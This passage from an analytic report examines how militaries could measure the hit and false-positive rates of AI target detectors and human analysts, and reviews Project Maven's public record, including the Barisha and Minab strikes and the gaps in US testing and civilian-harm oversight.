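Airports test their X-ray screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags and recording whether the screener reports them. An army can do the same:

1. Collect tiles whose contents someone has established without the detector's help, some with vehicles and some empty.
2. Slip them into the analyst's queue at random, with places and dates that look ordinary.
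3. Record her answers, then tell her which tiles were tests.
4. Remove every planted tile before the report goes out, since a commander might otherwise act on a tank that isn't there.

Reviewing ten tiles with planted vehicles and ten empty tiles takes an analyst ten minutes a day. After a month, the army has 300 results of each kind and can estimate her hit rate to within about 4.5 percentage points and her false-positive rate to within 2.5.

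Tiles planted in the queue test only the analyst. To test the detector as well, technicians have to insert vehicles into the incoming image before the scan. If they planted 300 vehicles this way, the detector in the example would flag about 240, and about 204 would reach the final report. The army knows how many it planted, so it can count the misses without opening the discarded tiles.

The result holds only for vehicles like the planted ones, which come from pictures in which somebody found a vehicle. Suppose half the enemy's vehicles are now under new nets, and the detector finds 10% of those. The planted tests would still give a hit rate of 80%, but the true rate would have fallen to 45%. If a vehicle is pasted into a picture, the detector may also respond to a sharp edge or a shadow at the wrong angle rather than to the vehicle. Analysts may learn to spot the tests and look harder at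 them than at real tiles.

### Second readings and outside evidence

A blind second reading avoids artificial images. Two analysts judge the same tiles without seeing each other's answers, and the overlap between their finds indicates how many vehicles both missed. If one finds a vehicles, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, then

estimated total = a × b / m

Two army analysts each find 47 of the 59 vehicles in the queue. About 38 of the vehicles they find are the same, which gives an estimated total of 58 (47 × 47 / 38). Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

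The army must remove false confirmations before making this estimate. Each analyst also confirms 77 empty tiles, about four of which are the same for both, and including them would raise the estimate to 366 vehicles. The method also assumes that the two analysts' misses are unrelated. If 12 of the 59 vehicles stood under trees where neither analyst could see them, and both analysts found the other 47, the estimate would be 47 and each analyst would appear to have a hit rate of 100%.

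To find vehicles the detector missed, the army should start from evidence outside the imagery, which can reveal vehicles that no analyst could see. It should list vehicles whose location at a given time is known from a patrol, an intercepted message or a captured document, find the image tiles that covered those locations at the time, and check whether the detector flagged the vehicles. If it flagged 28 of 40, the hit rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. If the army instead starts from its detections and checks which were right, it learns only its precision. Investigations of civilian harm have the same limit because they begin with something the army attacked.

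Such a list is rarely representative. A tank that uses its radio or stands beside a road is probably easier to photograph than one in a barn. A patrol's report is also not independent evidence if the patrol set out because of a detection.

### What a low overrule rate means

The easiest measure to collect is a log of how often analysts overrule the detector. In the army's queue, the analyst rejects 92% of the tiles, which is roughly right when so few contain vehicles. The log is harder to interpret where the threshold is high and most flags are correct. If 90% of flags are correct, a perfect analyst overrules 10%, but so does one who rejects every tenth tile without looking. The careless analyst's reports are still 10% false positives and omit a tenth of the flagged vehicles.

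A low overrule rate may mean that the detector is good. It may also mean that analysts accept its flags because of automation bias, because they lack time, or because rejecting a flag requires a written explanation while accepting it takes one key press. Planted false flags help to distinguish these explanations. If analysts overrule 2% of ordinary flags but 90% of planted false ones, the detector's flags are probably reliable. If they accept most of the planted ones, their agreement is not evidence that the detector is good. The overrule rate does not measure misses in either case, because analysts cannot overrule the detector on tiles they never open.

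For each tile, the log should record the score, the threshold, the detector's version, the time the analyst spent, and whether she made the decision or the software applied a default. A sudden change in the overrule rate after an update or late in a shift is usually more informative than the rate itself. Fast review alone is weak evidence of error, since the reviewers in the Missouri missile-site search were both fast and accurate.

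### When analysts' decisions become training labels

Armed forces also want to use analysts' decisions to improve the detector. In June 2026, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who oversees operations at NGA, described what he called a "virtuous data cycle", according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Software scans an image and helps the analyst choose what to look at, she adds her interpretation, and the agency feeds her observations back into its AI systems. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also lists converting analysts' observations into labels as an objective.

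Retraining the detector on analysts' reports improves it only where analysts looked and were right. Suppose the army trains a new detector on one day's results, labelling every reported tile "vehicle" and every other tile "empty". Of the 152 tiles labelled "vehicle", 84 are empty. Of the 100 real vehicles, 32 are labelled "empty", because the detector discarded 20 and the analyst rejected 12. Many of these 32 will be hidden or unfamiliar. The new detector learns to give such vehicles lower scores, so fewer of them reach an analyst and even fewer are labelled "vehicle" in the next set of training data.

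A detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would appear to have a hit rate and precision of 100% when tested on those same labels, even though it found only 68% of the vehicles and its actual precision was 45%.

The army can weaken this feedback by labelling unopened tiles "unknown" instead of "empty", and by adding vehicles found in random checks or through other sources. It can also pay people outside the daily review to label images. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) reported that NGA planned a labelling contract with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million. Such labels are independent of the detector only if the annotators don't start from its boxes.

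The images used for testing need stricter protection. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, has no images in common with the others, and testers must withhold it from the developers. It must represent real operations and include conditions absent from the training data. Testers should enlarge it over time.

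These rules control who sees the images, but they don't cover how testers establish what the images contain. A secret test set labelled from accepted detections would have the same errors as the training data. Several analysts should therefore label the test tiles without seeing the detector's output, and settle disagreements with other evidence. All tiles from one place and date should go into the same set, because two pictures of one convoy taken an hour apart are nearly duplicates. Testers also need fresh tiles from time to time, because each time developers adjust the detector to raise its score, they fit it a little more closely to that particular test.

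Faster retraining leaves less time to measure a model's errors. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. A new version could be in use before anyone has collected independent images to test it on.

### Testing and accreditation in the United States

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which sets out practices developed for a US national security commission, counts monitoring as part of fielding a system. The Department of Defense manual now requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (the hit rate), a way of evaluating the human-machine team, and a plan for monitoring the system. Test organisations must also make it possible to detect changes in the incoming data in good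 time and support a return to an earlier version if problems arise.

The manual sets no minimum hit rate and does not require anyone to sample discarded images. It defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, which is misleading when targets are rare. It also excludes generative AI until testing methods mature, so it does not cover language-model agents that interpret detections and draft reports.

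Manuals set out what testing must cover and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. In February 2025 the office for developmental testing, which covers systems still under development, issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that wrote the manual, has since lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Testing can continue because operational test agencies elsewhere in the department run the tests. But the office approves departures from the manual for programmes on its oversight list, and it has fewer people to examine the evidence.

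NGA launched its own scheme, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence), as a pilot in September 2024. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". Assessing how developers build and test a model is useful, but it does not measure what the model misses in service. Whitworth said the agency had accredited two models by May 2025, one of them used in NGA Maven.

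In 2026 NGA opened the accreditation scheme to industry with a campaign that ran until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes it as a 90-day process that could give successful companies an advantage. Accreditation cannot replace local checks, because a model that passes in July may still need a new threshold when it snows.

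NGA does not appear to have published the campaign's outcome, the accredited models' test results or any error rates from the field. Its website credits Maven with improving models "to meet or exceed human" performance, but gives no figures and does not define the comparison. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said the best measure of the year was how quickly the models produced results. He reported that this delay had improved by 80%, but gave no hit rate or false-positive rate.

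## Project Maven: the public record, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven has tested these mechanisms in real operations, but the evidence about it is patchy. Its budget is secret, and for years it has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Most of what outsiders know comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which draws on hundreds of interviews. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) calls it neutral but says readers may wonder whether officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view. People also tend to remember dramatic events, so interviews are better evidence of how something went wrong than of how often it did.

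### Why the first operators switched it off

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, conceived the project and ran it until late 2021. For the demonstration that won it approval, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

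The Maven team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause little fuss, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The first models were originally trained to recognise things like wedding cakes and bridal veils, she said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). Early on, they mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus.

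The special operators in Somalia soon disconnected the software. It marked everything in view, and its marks flickered because it scored each frame of video separately. A mark flickers when an object's score keeps crossing the detection threshold. Suppose a man's score passes the threshold in 80% of frames. At thirty frames a second, if the frames were independent, the box around him would appear or vanish nearly ten times a second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real flicker would be slower, but the box around any object that scores near the threshold will still flicker. Averaging the scores over a second would steady the box but add a short delay.

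Kraus reports that even after the operators began using the software again, more than half its detections were wrong. That is a good result compared with the worked example, in which about 95% of the army's flags are wrong. But precision that is acceptable for a queue can be too low for live video. The army's analyst opens her tiles one at a time, whereas the operators were watching live video in which wrong boxes competed with real people for their attention. The tank-icon experiment described earlier found that false marks of this kind make people miss targets.

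The Maven team sent a skilled drone analyst to work beside the operators and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder. Then, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. The incident shows that the software and the screeners sometimes made different mistakes, which is why combining them is worthwhile. It doesn't show how often this happened, or how often the software marked bushes where no one was hiding.

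In another story, US forces called off a drone strike just before launch because an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. Maven took less than a second, but *Point, click, destroy* makes clear that this time came from a test on the same video feed. A test on a scene known to contain a man can measure how fast the software finds him, but not how often it detects men who aren't there.

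The story suggests that looking for civilians near a target would be a good use of the software. A detector used this way should have a much lower threshold than one that looks for targets, because failing to detect a bystander may get him killed, while mistaking a bush for a person only delays the strike.

### Points of interest in Ukraine

By 2018 Maven had reached more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan. Google, an early supplier, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, and in 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps began testing how the platform could help with targeting.

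After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps passed the Ukrainians "points of interest", which often gave a potential target's elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. According to Kraus, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Manson describes the term as military language for everything before a decision to target, so the 267 is a count of points shared, some of which may have been wrong or already gone. Nobody has published how many the Ukrainians attacked.

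Such a count can rise because there is more imagery, there are more enemy vehicles or analysts work faster. It can also rise because somebody lowered the detection threshold, which in the worked example can add thousands of flags a day but find only 15 more vehicles. Analysts would reject most of the mistaken flags, but the army would still send out more reports.

*Point, click, destroy* also reports that Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre well after its introduction in Ukraine. Over the army's 25,000 square kilometres, that would mean 250,000 false positives a day, about 160 times as many as in the worked example, and more than 2,000 hours of review. An army with such a detector has to search small areas, raise the threshold or ignore most of the detections. The figure comes without a hit rate, so it's unclear whether the detector was poor or someone had chosen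 a low threshold to avoid misses.

Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly approving the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may be automation bias, but it may also be a sensible response to easy images, since reviewers in the Missouri missile-site search spent 1.2 seconds on each candidate and were mostly right. If 90% of the detections that reached the officer were correct, a perfect reviewer would accept three in a row 73% of the time. If half were correct, that would fall to about 12%. Planted false detections would show whether the officer was checking.

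### What the larger counts include

The largest published counts come from the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The software generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in that time, so prewar lists probably supplied many of the other targets. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) gives the Trump administration's total of 11,000 by the 32nd day, or about 340 a day.

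Foreign Policy In Focus gives a later total of 13,500 US strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. This would be evidence about image detection only if "supported" means that a detector found the target. It could also mean just that an officer viewed the target on Maven's map.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) told Manson that large language models had made targeting five times as fast and allowed the United States to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day, about 15 times the daily average in the first month in Iran. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, one person approving every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each,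 or 72 seconds if twenty people shared the work.

The most quoted claim about saved labour concerns a 20-person team in the 18th Airborne Corps. According to Airwars, Whitworth said that this team, using Maven, had outperformed the 2,000 people who handled targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about a thousand targets for that war, whereas one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

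Whitworth's figures imply that each person did at least 100 times as much, and Sankar's imply a gain of 1,300 to 2,600 times. Their staffing figures for 2003 differ by a factor of 20 to 40, presumably because they counted different jobs. Both officials had reasons to promote the system. Neither comparison seems to include the people elsewhere who collect intelligence and label images. Neither includes an error rate, and approving targets a hundred times as fast is a much smaller gain if the team also approves more of the wrong ones.

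### The strike at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

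The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maimed Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says the three worked at an olive press and his friends were driving him home. The US military says they were enemy combatants. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said their van had "displayed hostile intent".

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes a redacted Pentagon assessment from 2020, which the broadcaster obtained by suing for it. The assessment gives this sequence:

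1. At the start of the operation, troops fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors. Barakat says that he and his friends saw no such warning.
2. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just engaged combatants. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead.
3. The van drove 165 metres along the road, and US forces did nothing to ward it off.
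4. At 11:27 p.m. an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving.
5. The men fled the van, and US forces fired at them again.

An attack requires three judgements. The first was correct, because a vehicle was there. The second was also correct as far as it went, because the Pentagon's assessment calls the vehicle a panel van. If Barakat is telling the truth, the third judgement, that the people inside were hostile, was wrong.

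The evidence for that judgement was thin. NPR calculates that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react to the warning shots on an unlit road. Warning shots help identify attackers only if hostile and innocent drivers would respond differently. If, for example, 95% of attackers and 90% of innocent drivers would fail to stop in that time, a van with a 20% chance of being hostile before the shots would have about a 21% chance after failing to stop.

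A pilot also thought explosions from the van showed that it was carrying weapons. The explosions came after the first hit, so they could not have justified it, and the assessment could not establish what they were. Officials withdrew an early claim that someone had fired from the van. An analyst recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, later found no record of such an annex.

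The commander had a reason to act quickly. When the warning shots landed, the van was about 180 metres from US troops, or 27 seconds away at the same speed, and it could have been carrying a bomb. His soldiers might have died if he had waited. This danger makes his decision easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the men were hostile.

Central Command judged the claim of civilian deaths "not credible", apparently without contacting Barakat. It asked NPR for details of its interviews in 2023. NPR (2024) reported that an advocacy group had sent the Pentagon receipts showing that Barakat transported olives in the days before the strike. The Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results, according to Shabibi.

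If the detector's task was to find vehicles, Barisha would count as a success in a test. But finding the van gave the commander little or no evidence about who was in it, and he had to decide within about two minutes. Better detection can therefore lead to more wrongful attacks if it produces more such decisions without better evidence of hostility. It is unclear how much the software mattered that night. NPR's account of the assessment describes troops watching the van and doesn't mention an algorithm, and the van was heading towards them anyway.

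### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, gives the counts from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. (The deaths per strike follow from them.)

| | Two years before | Two years after |
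|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, but a difference that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

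The rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The effect on practice is disputed. Informed Comment (2018) reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, said he would keep the requirement. Shabibi's article adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

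These changes began about nine months before Maven arrived, and so did the rise in strikes. Amnesty International, which counts strikes separately, recorded 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The largest increase came in a year when Maven was present for at most a month. The arrival date also doesn't show when the software began to affect strikes, because the operators disconnected it at first.

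Maven may still have contributed, since a system designed to find more targets faster can be expected to lead to more strikes. To test this, a researcher would need to compare strikes that used Maven's detections with similar strikes that did not, all conducted under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the article acknowledges that without this information it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw conclusions.

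The article also says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair criticism of officials who claim it did, but the Somali figures can't show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

According to DeCamp (2026), in *US Launches More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing Campaign*, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. This may make later comparisons harder.

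### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. According to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times, at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children younger than 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

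People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blame the analysts who build target lists years in advance, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). On this account, the site was probably already on a list, so no detector's threshold was involved. The missile may have gone exactly where its operators sent it, and the mistake was to identify the building as part of a military base.

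The review procedure helps explain how such a mistake could go unnoticed. People normally recheck a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who has only outdated information has little reason to suspect anything, and so may never request the comparison for the sites that most need it. It would be safer to run the comparison on every planned target and send any that have changed to a person.

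Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. That is plausible, because the new wall and entrance were visible and a business listing showed the school. But a new wall doesn't identify a school, and over ten years many sites on a long list will have gained walls, sheds and roads, so the army would face a queue full of harmless changes. Whoever opened the image of Minab would also need the business listing to interpret it.

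AI's role is still unresolved. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. An initial US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but Foreign Policy In Focus reports that the Pentagon has not released a final conclusion.

### What law and policy ask of the person who approves

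Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"* (2026) that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but this statement does not establish how carefully they will make those decisions.

The 1977 Additional Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and if they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, but under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must also presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

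A detection alone can't satisfy these duties, and how much more is feasible depends on the time available. The commander at Barisha had about two minutes, while analysts in the Minab case had years, so the same duties required far more of the analysts, including checking whether the intelligence was still current.

The pace of the Iran campaign isn't enough to determine whether approvers met this standard. Many reviewers can work at once, and most of their work on planned targets comes before the strike, so a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't tell us how long each review took. To determine this, investigators need the time spent on each target and a record of what the approver saw.

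The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets no minimum time per decision. The directive applies to weapon systems, and whether Maven is one is arguable. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapon system. Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but according to Bot Mutiny's summary, it would not cover Maven because the UN definition includes only systems that both select and strike a target.

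Software can also do some of the reasoning that these rules expect from people. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. An approver who starts from a finished justification may look for reasons to agree with it. A system's stated confidence can also mislead her. In 2021 an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting system had been right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence.

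The Pentagon is pushing for wider use of Maven while reducing oversight. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven an official programme of record and pushed for every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September. The month before, according to Military Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre by about 90% and Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Those cuts leave fewer people to discover when an approval was wrong. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has also sharply reduced its testing of major weapons.

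### Why the error rates remain unknown

The Pentagon has published neither Maven's thresholds nor the rules that decide which detections get a second reviewer. It has some good reasons for secrecy. For example, an enemy who learned that the detector finds 80% of vehicles in the open but 20% under a certain net could use more of those nets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate concerns his own field and no public test supports it, but it does address misses, which officials' counts of targets found and struck leave out.

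Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the military may not have the records it would need. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

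When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. If the second statement is true, the first means only that investigators found no record of AI use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

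If the army in the worked example kept records like these, it could count its 152 daily reports and any strikes that followed, but it couldn't trace a wrongful strike back to the detector, the threshold or the analyst. It therefore wouldn't know which to correct.
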